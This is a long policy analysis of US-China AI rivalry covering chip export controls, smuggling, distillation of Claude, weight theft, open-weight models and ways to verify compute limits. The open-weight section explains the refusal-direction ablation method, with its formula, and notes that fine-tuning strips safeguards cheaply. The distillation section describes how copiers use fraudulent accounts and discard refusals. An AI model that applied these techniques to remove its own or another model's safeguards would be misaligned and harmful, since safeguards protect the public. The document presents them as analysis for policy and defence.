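Nobody publishes a full count of the world's AI chips, so every estimate rests on partial data. Epoch AI gathered public records of more than 500 AI supercomputers and found that, in March 2025, the United States had about 75% of their total performance and China about 15%. The records covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, and Chinese owners had become more secretive. Epoch AI also sorted machines by location, so a data centre in Malaysia would count as Malaysian even if all its customers were Chinese.

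China's own production of AI chips is small but growing. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 of them that year. A few months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best chip in 2026, twice as many as in 2025. That implies a 2025 output of about 300,000, which is above Kessler's maximum.

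Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated that Huawei's production would equal 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, measured by total computing power rather than number of chips. The share falls even as Huawei makes more, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. McGuire supports the controls, but he made generous assumptions about Huawei's output.

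On Kessler's estimate, licensing a single large order from Nvidia could have given China more compute than Huawei produced in all of 2025. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a TPP of about 12,500, so 200,000 of them total 2.5 billion, while 200,000 H200s total 3.2 billion.

Smuggling is harder to measure. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they relied on press reports and other scattered evidence. If the middle estimate is right and the chips were all H100s, their total TPP was nearly as high as that of the million or so H20s that Nvidia was expected to sell to China legally that year. In that case, enforcement could matter as much as where BIS sets its thresholds.

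The evidence that large-scale smuggling happens is firmer. In December 2025 the Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. A year later, Huang acknowledged to senators that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China. The Business Times reports that a federal indictment alleges Megaspeed helped divert American AI technology to China; the company denies wrongdoing. House Democrats are asking whether officials mishandled the Megaspeed investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

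Chinese companies say they are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip bans, not money. Tencent told investors in November 2025 that it would spend less than planned that year because AI chips were in short supply. In December 2025, DeepSeek wrote in a technical report that its V3.2 model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. Lin Junyang, then one of Alibaba's AI leaders, told a conference in Beijing that American compute might be "one to two orders of magnitude larger than ours" (10 to 100 times as large). The remark is quoted by FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the AI Overwatch Act, but Lin was speaking to a Chinese audience and had no obvious reason to exaggerate his own company's weakness.

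The controls explain only part of the shortage, since American companies also spend far more than Chinese ones. Five large American technology companies invested over $400 billion in 2025, according to ABC News, while Alibaba had promised about $53 billion over three years. But Tencent's statement suggests that some Chinese companies would have spent more if they could have bought the chips.

It is less certain that the shortage has preserved the American lead, because Chinese models remain only months behind and the gap seems to have narrowed in 2026. Supporters of the controls can fairly reply that the effects take time. Chinese developers bought good Nvidia chips legally until late 2023, and Huawei obtained about two million chip components from Taiwan's TSMC through an intermediary until 2024, but those stocks are ageing. If China gets few new American chips, legally or by smuggling,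 and its models are still only a few months behind at the end of 2027, that argument will be much less convincing.

### Huang and Amodei

Jensen Huang and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disagree about the effect of selling chips to China. In remarks prepared for a House committee interview on 1 December, Huang said that restricting American suppliers could leave Huawei with a protected market in which to grow and spread its standards. He warned against repeating "the same mistake we made with 5G", the mobile network technology in which Huawei became a world leader. Amodei wrote in July that "we should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China." He thinks chips are the main American advantage and that selling them would speed up China's AI development.

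Nvidia has a financial interest in selling chips to China. Huang valued China's AI market at $50 billion in 2025, and the company still earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. Anthropic gains if Chinese developers can't buy scarce chips, because it needs large numbers of them and competes with those developers' much cheaper models.

The dispute is partly about whether an H200 sold in China replaces a Huawei chip or adds to it. If a Chinese company buys the H200 instead of a Huawei chip, China's compute barely changes and Huawei loses a customer, as Huang hopes. If the company buys both, the sale adds to China's compute, as Amodei fears. For now, buying both seems more likely, because Chinese developers report shortages and a company short of chips will generally buy whatever it can get. This could change if Huawei's output catches up with demand.

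Huang is right that the controls helped Huawei find customers. He said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Losing those customers also weakens CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI developers write their programs for. Z.ai said in January 2026 that it had trained an image model entirely on Huawei hardware, and each such project makes the next one easier.

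But Beijing helped create the protected market. Chinese officials discouraged purchases of the H20 and restricted imports of the H200 after Washington had agreed to allow their sale. China had also been subsidising its chip industry since 2014, well before the controls. American sales would therefore probably not keep China dependent for long, because Beijing has decided to end that dependence. Another weakness of the 5G comparison is that Huawei won foreign 5G customers by supplying plenty of good, cheap equipment, while its AI chips are scarce even in China.

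China's dependence on American chips gives Washington influence only while Washington can plausibly threaten to cut off supply, and each threat gives Chinese customers another reason to switch suppliers. The three-month H20 ban in 2025 probably persuaded more of them to switch than any speech by a Chinese official did.

Chinese developers' statements support Amodei's claim about the importance of compute better than their models' results do, which count somewhat against it. His position on chipmaking equipment is easier to defend than his position on chips, because a chip adds a fixed amount of compute and loses value within a few years, while a lithography machine makes chips for a decade or more. The advantage of controlling equipment may not last, though. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine in Shenzhen, but it had not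 yet made any working chips.

Huang has also moved toward his critics' position. On 30 November Nvidia said it would support efforts in Congress to decide which chips, and how many, could go to countries of concern (Stepansky 2026, *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*). Nvidia will also require foreign companies that rent out its chips to use a tool that verifies where the chips are and who is using them. Banks reminded Huang at the Senate hearing that Nvidia had lobbied hard against a similar bill a year earlier.

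### Did the controls stop the safety talks?

The events of 2026 suggest that controls and talks can coexist. In July, Senate leaders added the three bills to the defence bill, and Beijing denounced them. In September, the two governments announced the incident channel without any American concession on chips. In November, the Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite the new rule.

The same thing happened under Biden. BIS tightened the controls in October 2023, and a month later Xi agreed to official talks on AI. BIS tightened them again in December 2024, about two weeks after the statement in Lima on nuclear weapons.

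Beijing has usually retaliated against the chip controls by restricting mineral exports, and has been readier to suspend talks over Taiwan. One day after the December 2024 rule, it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons. It cut off climate and military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, and it suspended arms-control talks in 2024 after American weapons sales to the island.

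This evidence has limits. The H200 decision left American policy looser for most of 2026 than it had been a year earlier, so Beijing faced a real tightening only in November. The new rule may be why the AI exchange due that month has not visibly taken place, though neither government has said so. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the chip curbs would test the détente. The September agreement also required very little of Beijing. Deeper cooperation, in which Chinese engineers showed Americans their test results, would need more trust and might not survive a new round of controls.

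Apart from any effect on the talks, the controls may also make Chinese AI less safe. A developer short of compute will probably prioritize new models over safety tests. Shortages may also encourage open-weight releases, since a company without enough chips to serve millions of customers can still attract them by letting them run the model elsewhere. Chinese developers have other reasons for both practices, so it is hard to say how much the controls contribute.

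### Should Washington trade controls for safety promises?

Chinese officials regard the controls as containment, and they can cite Sullivan's goal of "as large of a lead as possible", which goes beyond keeping chips out of missiles. Most of the withheld chips would have gone to companies that run shopping sites and chatbots. American officials reply that China's government can make any of those companies help its armed forces, so selling to a civilian company doesn't guarantee civilian use. Both points can be true, and together they explain why Beijing doubts that Washington would lift the controls in return for good behaviour.

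Washington has already bargained over chip controls, though it did so to get rare earths. China refines about 90% of the world's supply of these metals, which are used in the magnets of electric motors and guided weapons. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for several of them in response to Trump's tariffs, and some carmakers soon had to stop production. When the administration allowed sales of the H20 chip to China again in July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision was part of the deal over magnets.

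It happened again that autumn. In late September BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any business they owned at least half of, a change known as the Affiliates Rule. Ten days later China announced much wider controls on rare earths. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, both governments suspended their measures for a year. PolicyRisk's *One-Year Halt on Tighter Export Rules for Watchlisted Firms* gives 10 November 2026 as the date the American rule was to return. China can therefore win relief from controls without promising anything on safety, and it would be odd for Beijing to offer safety commitments as well.

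Supporters of relaxing chip controls in exchange for safety commitments still have a reasonable case. Chinese negotiators want chips more than anything else from the United States. The controls will also lose value as Huawei's chips improve, so Washington may get more for relaxing them now than in five years. And some safety steps, such as letting outsiders test a model before its release, burden Chinese companies enough that Beijing might not agree to them without getting something in return.

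However, the exchange is lopsided because a delivered chip works for years, while a government can drop a promise to test models at any time, and the other side may not find out. The United States could also easily lose more from the chip sale than it gains from the testing. In the earlier worked example, which used invented figures, joint testing was worth $5 billion to the United States and each month of lead was worth $20 billion. A chip sale that shortened the lead by about eight days would therefore cancel the benefit of testing.

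Supporters of a trade also face the problem that Beijing has restricted imports of the H200, so offering the chip is worth little in a negotiation. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials wanted the United States to relax its limits on high-bandwidth memory instead. That memory would help Huawei make more of its own chips, so it would weaken the American position for much longer than a shipment of H200s would.

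Offering chips for safety could also encourage Beijing to withhold precautions it would otherwise take, in the hope of trading them for chips. The nuclear hotline and the Incidents at Sea agreement both survived bad periods in US-Soviet relations, partly because neither depended on a trade concession. This is a stronger argument against offering chips for small measures, such as the incident channel, than against offering them for commitments that China would otherwise have little reason to accept.

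The AI Overwatch Act would bar a president from allowing Blackwell sales to China for 18 months. Chinese negotiators would then have no reason to hold out for the chips, and it would be easier to keep safety talks separate from chip negotiations. But Washington couldn't offer Blackwells even in exchange for a very good agreement.

If Washington ever wanted to offer China compute in exchange for safety commitments, rented compute would be better than chips. The operator of a data centre in Malaysia or Texas can cut off a Chinese customer within minutes if Beijing breaks a promise, and the customer never has the chips. BIS could license such rentals under the November rule. Chinese companies would be reluctant to run sensitive work on machines that Americans could switch off or monitor, but they rented many such machines before the rule, so some would accept the offer.

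## What can policy do about models and know-how that spread without chip sales?

A Chinese developer that can't buy or rent American chips can still train on an American model's answers, obtain stolen weights, read what Americans publish, or hire someone who has worked in an American lab. The US government has weaker tools for blocking these ways of gaining know-how than for blocking chip shipments, and blocking some of them could hurt American AI more than Chinese AI.

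### Distillation

Developers often use distillation, training one model on another's outputs, to make cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about Chinese companies that distil American models without permission. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so a Chinese laboratory must use a reseller, which spreads the requests over thousands of fraudulent accounts. The laboratory can collect good answers and train its own model to imitate them. It can also have Claude write practice tasks, or grade attempts by the laboratory's model to supply the scores reinforcement learning needs.

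Anthropic has published the most detailed accusations, starting in February 2026 with Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

| Accused company | When Anthropic made the claim | Alleged exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | 13 million |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | 28.8 million |
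| Alibaba | September 2026 | 151 million |

The June figure comes from a letter to senators, reported by Tom's Hardware (2026), about activity between April and June. The September figure comes from a longer review, and Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) puts the total for five campaigns at nearly 200 million exchanges. Anthropic may have found more because the copying grew, because it looked at a longer period or because it got better at detecting copying.

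Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, other firms' observations. It traced some accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek. When it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These details make the accusations credible, but outsiders can't check them because Anthropic published totals and a sample prompt rather than the underlying records. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses. TechInformed notes that other American laboratories have made similar accusations.

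The US government backed the charge on 8 September in a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The advisory names six Chinese companies, the four Anthropic named plus StepFun and Z.ai, and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

Parts of the advisory are careless. The agencies list American models that DeepSeek copied "between late 2024 and mid-2025", but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download and build on. These slips are a reason not to rely on the advisory for exactly which company copied which models, but they don't refute the main charge.

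In material published with its 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek said it had not deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages it collected contained some of them. China's Commerce Ministry responded to the threat of sanctions by accusing Washington of double standards. The complaint has some merit, because American developers trained their models on other people's writing, often without asking. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books. Fortune (2026) describes the dispute as one over what counts as theft and what is standard industry practice.

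Washington has few legal tools against unauthorised distillation. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, reports that export controls don't cover it. Bessent floated sanctions in July, when he said the administration was finding evidence that Chinese models were built on American ones, according to Asia Times (2026). As of late November, Washington does not appear to have sanctioned anyone for distillation. It did put Apex, an Alibaba company in Singapore, on the Entity List, which restricts what Americans can supply to a foreign company. But Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*, reports that the reason was alleged chip diversion, which Alibaba denies.

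Sanctions on a company like Moonshot would penalize copying, but they couldn't recall a model that people have already downloaded. They would also give Beijing a reason to suspend the AI dialogue.

### How much can distillation explain?

Even the largest alleged copying campaign would yield little text compared with the data used to train a model. If each of Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the total would be about 300 billion, less than 1% of the 36 trillion that Alibaba says it used to train its Qwen3 models. To build a strong model from copied answers, a company first needs a good base model, which takes a lot of compute and skilled engineers.

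A small amount of the right data can still improve a model a great deal late in training. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions, produced with the help of its own much larger model, R1. The Qwen model then scored 72.6% on a hard mathematics competition, below R1's 79.8% but well above the 47% that the same base model scored when DeepSeek used large-scale reinforcement learning instead.

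Kimi K3 is a harder case. The agencies say Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic (2026) mentions a distillation case involving one of its most advanced models. But Fable 5 replaced Anthropic's previous flagship only in June, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, data from Fable 5 could have shaped only the final stage of training. That data might explain some of the model's skill at building websites, but it can't explain how Moonshot trained a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

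People familiar with Z.ai's plans told Reuters that its next flagship, GLM-5.5, missed a November release partly because American safeguards against copying had improved (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but new limits on rented compute could push the release into 2027. If this account is right, the safeguards contributed to a delay of a month or two, and the compute rule could cause a longer one. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas compute. These accounts are the best evidence on timing, but they are anonymous and come from companies that might like to blame Washington for delays. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also describes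 the two clampdowns as a serious threat to Chinese developers.

So distillation probably explains a few months of Chinese progress in particular skills, such as coding and using tools, rather than most of what Chinese models can do. That is still a lot when the whole US lead is four to eight months. Anthropic argues that distillation makes Chinese laboratories look more inventive than they are, and so makes chip controls look less effective. A developer that is short of compute also has more reason to copy, so tighter chip controls would push more companies into distillation unless defences against it improved too.

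### Making copying harder

American developers can look for thousands of accounts sending similar questions about one narrow skill, check customers' identities and share their findings with each other. The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers to make them less useful as training data.

All of these measures affect honest customers too. A university group that sends a model 50,000 similar questions for an experiment looks much like a distiller. If the developer secretly gave the group worse answers, its results would be wrong and the researchers wouldn't know why. Strict identity checks also lead some customers to use other models, since a small company in Nairobi that can't pass an American developer's checks can download Qwen in an afternoon.

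Blocking distillation would reduce a shared risk as well as protect the American lead. Anthropic warns that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. A copier can collect the original's answers about hacking and leave out its refusals, so the skill spreads without the safeguards.

### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole model at once, including abilities the developer has kept from the public. The weights of a model the size of Kimi K3, stored with four bits for each parameter, fit in a 1.4-terabyte file. A connection of one gigabit per second could carry that file out of a data centre in about three hours. The thief might be a hacker, a bribed employee or someone with physical access to the servers.

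There is little public evidence of such theft. In 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology, but not its models. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit China. A well-executed theft of weights might never become public, so the lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring.

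Stealing a model would temporarily erase the American lead in that model's abilities. The thief would still need chips to run it and would not learn how to train its successor. Stealing a publicly released model six months ahead of China's best would give China roughly what its developers could have built in six months. An unreleased model would help China more, and one that could do AI research would help much more.

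Limiting how fast data can leave the servers is one of the simpler defences. At 10 megabits per second, the same theft would take 13 days instead of three hours, which gives security staff a chance to notice. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun using such limits. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) lists 38 kinds of attack and sets out five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand the most capable states. RAND expected that level to take years to reach and to require help from the government's security agencies. Security that strict would also slow down the company's researchers, who use the weights every day, and a company in a close race has little reason to accept that unless its rivals do too.

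The United States should want better security against model theft even if China's intentions were entirely peaceful. A criminal who stole a frontier model could run it without any of the developer's monitoring, and Chinese banks would be as exposed as American ones. American developers can also improve their security without any agreement with Beijing.

### Published research and open-weight models

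Anyone can read a published method, and an open-weight release also includes a working model. Knowledge has moved in both directions between the US and China. Google researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and American engineers have since studied DeepSeek's papers on training with less compute. Reuters reported in 2024 that Chinese researchers with links to the army had adapted Meta's Llama for military questions.

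The developer of a closed model can screen requests, ban users and fix mistakes. An open-weight model comes only with the safeguards trained into it, and users can remove those by training it further on examples of a model complying with harmful requests.

They may not even need to train it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that refusals in 13 open models depended largely on one pattern of internal activity. As a model processes a request, its activity at each step is a long list of numbers, *x*. The researchers compared the average activity for harmful and harmless requests, and the difference gave them a direction, *r*, which they scaled to length one. They then removed that direction from the model's activity:

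*x*′ = *x* − (*r* · *x*)*r*

Because *x*′ has no component along *r*, the model mostly stops refusing, while its other abilities barely change. Newer models may resist this method, but the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost of removing the safeguards from Z.ai's latest open model at a few thousand dollars of compute.

Removing dangerous information before training is more durable. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data of small models. This barely reduced the models' general abilities, and extensive later training on the subject did not restore the missing knowledge. However, a user could still supply the information in a prompt. The method works less well for hacking, because attacking software takes much the same knowledge as writing and repairing it.

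Since nobody can rely on the safeguards in a released model, the decision to release it matters to people in both countries. If developers in one country held back a model that could design a pathogen and a company in the other then released an equally capable one, the first country's restraint would only have delayed the release of that capability.

### What the House chairmen found

American companies have become keen users of Chinese open-weight models. The Republican chairmen of two House committees investigated this for seven months and published their findings on 20 November 2026. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash, which like Airbnb had paid Chinese developers nothing, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each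 cost at least $5,000 to run, and it estimated that replacing one could take six months.

The chairmen found that companies chose these models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best, and that American developers offered nothing comparable at the price. They compared the situation to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress eventually paid $5 billion to replace, and warned that models are harder to trace because companies adapt and rename them.

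The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. A model running on an American server keeps working if its developer disappears, and the committees accept that running it there greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China. The supplier has little leverage over a model that a customer already has, but more over the next version. The chairmen note that some new licences require large users to negotiate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. Hidden flaws are a separate worry, since ordinary tests might not reveal that a model writes insecure code in rare circumstances.

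This trade does little to improve Chinese capability directly, since the companies pay nothing. But China gains influence, and developers around the world write tools that suit its models. The chairmen also say that American firms help supply the data used to train Chinese models, which helps China more directly and would be easier for Washington to restrict.

The House investigators' 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House*). They also want an American open-weight initiative. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) says the investigators had asked whether companies were being left to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones.

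An American open-weight programme would win back customers, but Chinese developers could download its models too. If the models were better than China's own, releasing them would give Chinese developers more capability than distillation does, and for free. A model slightly behind the best Chinese ones would give away little but might not attract many customers. The most sensible target is probably a model about as capable as the leading Chinese one, with better support and clearer security.

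### The case for open research

Washington could also require developers and universities to submit papers for review before publishing them. Since 1985, US policy has been to leave basic research unrestricted and classify the exceptions, on the reasoning that the United States gains more from the speed of open science than rivals gain from reading it. That reasoning is still plausible for universities, whose researchers can't test their ideas on the largest models and depend on each other's papers. It is weaker for companies' training methods, but American companies already keep most of those secret for commercial reasons. A review requirement would therefore mainly affect universities, whose research has the least need for secrecy.

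Openness also makes models safer in some ways. The researchers who found the refusal direction needed open weights to do it, and developers of closed models can use what they learned.

### Researchers who move

People carry knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which experiments failed and how to rescue a failing training run. A senior engineer who leaves an American laboratory for a Chinese one may help it more than any paper could. But most of the movement has favoured the United States. MacroPolo, an American research group, studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of the top researchers at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States.

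Most Chinese researchers who come to the United States stay. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did in 2025. China also depends less on returning researchers than it once did. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford found that more than half of the DeepSeek researchers they could trace had never left China to study or work, while about a quarter had spent time in the United States.

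The US government can refuse visas, screen employees and prosecute people who steal secrets. Since 2020 it has barred graduate students with ties to Chinese institutions that support the army. Narrow measures like these can stop particular leaks, but broad suspicion is harmful. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage in which it also prosecuted academics, often for failing to disclose Chinese ties. Yu Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and found that 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving.

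The worst case is that of Qian Xuesen, who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 American officials took away his security clearance because they suspected him of communism, and in 1955 they let him go to China, where he led the missile programme. Nobody can be sure he would have stayed if they had trusted him, but their suspicion led to China gaining the expertise they were trying to protect.

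Beijing has similar worries. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. Xiao, of Tsinghua's security centre, writes that researchers from the two countries have fewer chances to meet and worry that attending a safety discussion could make future travel harder. Xiao suggests meeting online or in third countries. Both governments could also promise not to hold attendance at approved safety meetings against visa applicants. This would reveal no technical information, but officials would still have to screen out people whose real purpose was to recruit or spy.

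### Measures that could serve both aims

Stronger security for model weights comes closest to serving both aims without a trade-off. American companies can improve their own defences without telling China anything. The two governments could also agree on precautions that companies already discuss publicly, such as limiting the data that leaves developers' servers and requiring two people to approve any copy of the weights. But sharing the details of a particular network, or the methods for catching an insider, would help the other country's spies get in.

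An agreement to test models before open release would be harder to arrange but would reduce more risk. OpenAI set a useful precedent in 2025, before it released its gpt-oss models. Its researchers trained a version to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, then compared it with OpenAI's danger threshold and with open models that were already available. This is the right test because it accounts for users removing the safeguards. It also shows how much a release would add to existing capabilities. Once a dangerous skill is freely available, blocking the next model with the same skill achieves little, so the tests matter most for the first open model to have it.

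If developers in each country ran this test themselves and shared only whether the model was above or below an agreed threshold, the other side would learn little that it couldn't find out by downloading the model a few weeks later. It would learn a secret only if a developer withheld a model, which would show that the country had something more dangerous than its public models. Sharing the questions or the harmful training data would reveal far more, and would give a careless recipient the means to build what the test is meant to prevent. Chinese companies would bear most of the burden, as with any strict rule on open releases, but Beijing might accept that if it is already considering keeping its best models at home.

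Working with Chinese companies to detect misuse needs the most care. American developers use much the same tools to catch criminals as to catch distillers, because both hide behind large groups of false accounts. If Anthropic fully explained how it recognises a ransomware gang, it would help Alibaba's engineers avoid detection too. The companies could safely share the results instead, such as the gang's server addresses, payment details and malicious files. Criminals change these often, so the information would soon be useless to a spy, but a Chinese company that received it the same day could still close the gang's accounts.

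## Could limits on AI be verified without exposing secrets?

Limits on AI could be only partly verified without exposing secrets. Governments can already find large data centres from space, and researchers are developing ways to confirm what a declared data centre does with its chips without looking at the models. Nobody has a reliable way to find a small hidden data centre, and small data centres matter more each year because developers need less and less compute to train a model of a given ability.

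### Why a good check gives things away

Suppose the two countries agreed to cap the compute that a company could use to train a model. To be sure that China was complying, American inspectors would want to know how many AI chips China has, where they are and what each has been used for. That information would also give them a target list for cyberattacks or missiles, a good idea of how Alibaba trains its models, and a fair guess at which data centres the army uses. Chinese inspectors would learn the same things about the United States.

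Limits on AI are harder to verify than limits on nuclear warheads because inspectors need to know what chips are used for, as well as how many there are. The same chip can be used to answer customers' questions one day and train a forbidden model the next. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors only needed to count the warheads on each other's missiles, which they could do while covers hid the warheads' shape.

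American chip controls give Beijing reasons to refuse inspections even if it intends to respect the limit. An honest Chinese declaration would list any smuggled Nvidia chips, and the Commerce Department could use that list as evidence. Inspectors at the factories that make Huawei's chips would see how many working chips each wafer yields, a figure American officials have had to guess at. Washington could promise not to use the findings for enforcement, but Beijing couldn't verify that promise.

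Most detailed proposals try to account only for compute. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) reason that a country can show it did no forbidden training run by showing that all its large-scale compute went to permitted work. They think this would be less intrusive than tracking other resources, such as algorithms.

### Counting chips

A count shows the most computing a country could do with its declared chips. New chips are easiest to count because so few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and that three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need. A register could track each chip from the factory to the data centre where it ends up, but a register kept at TSMC would miss Huawei's domestic production.

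Chips already in use are harder to count. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to the company that owned them, and it attributed another 1.1 million to China without identifying the owners. The other 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or unidentified owners. A country that wanted to cheat could leave some of its older chips off the initial list.

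Counting chips could begin fairly soon if the two governments allowed it, because it depends more on inspectors and serial numbers than on new technology. But it would reveal the size and location of every declared site. Governments would probably refuse to open military data centres, and an agreement that exempted them would leave each military free to train any AI model.

*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests a last resort for when neither government trusts the monitoring. States could switch off their chips and let the rival's inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. Inspectors can do this without learning what the chips were used for, so it may be the least revealing check. It is also the most expensive, because chips without power can't serve customers.

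### Satellites and power meters

Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission, because their extensive cooling equipment is visible from above. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable for sites above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but less reliable for smaller sites. Epoch AI used satellite images, building permits and company documents to locate sites holding 15% of the world's frontier AI chips. It looked only for very large sites and used public sources, so an intelligence agency should find a larger share.

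Satellite images reveal little that the other side's spies don't already have, but they are of limited use for verification. They show that a data centre exists and roughly how big it is, but not what its chips are doing. A government could also avoid notice by spreading its chips among small buildings or putting them in a factory that already uses a lot of electricity.

Inspectors can learn more from a power meter at a declared site. During training, thousands of chips calculate together, then pause to exchange results, and the site's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. Serving customers produces a less regular pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested whether a meter outside the chips could detect training hidden in a data centre whose operator claimed only to be serving customers. The meter readings revealed most disguised runs within a day. With the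 best disguise the researchers found, about one run in seven was still undetected after a day, but training an equally good model took 93% more compute. A 100-day run would therefore take 193 days on the same chips, with the meter recording throughout.

This is an encouraging result for a cheap device, though inspectors haven't yet tried it against a government with years to prepare. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) explains that the meter has to be outside the chip because the operator controls the chip and could falsify its internal readings. It also calculates the most hidden computing that could be consistent with a given power record. A rival could probably learn from a detailed record when a company is training and how well its engineers keep the chips busy. Inspectors could reduce this exposure by having the meter report only whether it had detected training.

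### Chips that report on themselves

A server can check roughly where a chip is by sending it a coded question and timing the answer. Light travels 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, and no signal can go faster. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within four thousandths of a second, the signal has covered at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of Singapore and can't be in China. A slow answer doesn't show that the chip is farther away, since the network may be busy.

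*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that if most AI chips had this feature, a government could track down a secret network of them, and that it would be a warning if a large number stopped responding at once. But smugglers who extracted a chip's secret code could leave the code on a computer in Singapore and take the chip to Shenzhen. Old chips without the feature would not respond.

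Nvidia already has a tool that checks a chip's location, so this method is technically close to ready for new American chips, but it is much further from being politically acceptable. A chip that reports to an American server resembles the backdoor that China's internet regulator suspected in the H20. American officials would be just as suspicious of a Huawei chip that reported on itself. Chips that also report their workload would reveal more and require even more trust.

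### Confirming a claim without showing the data

Inspectors can use cryptography to check a developer's account of a training run without reading its data or keeping a copy of its model. During training, the developer regularly saves the model and computes a hash of each saved version. A hash is a short code that changes completely if anything in the file changes, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it. The developer gives the inspectors only the hashes, and it can't later substitute a different version of the model because the hash wouldn't match.

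Later, the inspectors pick some stretches of the run at random. The developer repeats each stretch inside a sealed computer, which has no outside connection and reports only whether the result matches the next hash. Large groups of chips can round numbers slightly differently each time, so the computer has to allow small differences.

The inspectors don't need to repeat the whole run. If a fraction *f* of the stretches is false and they check *k* of them, their chance of finding at least one false stretch is

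1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If 1% of the stretches are false, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one. In a run of 10,000 stretches, those checks use only 3% of the original compute.

This method reveals the least about a model but is the furthest from use. Each government would have to believe that the other had not tampered with the sealed computer, which would probably contain chips designed in one of the two countries. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses part of this problem. It proposes a way to record all traffic between a data centre's chips and the outside world, as raw evidence for later checks, without a processor that both sides trust. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it, could in principle replace the sealed computer, but producing one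 for a large training run would take far too much computing power today.

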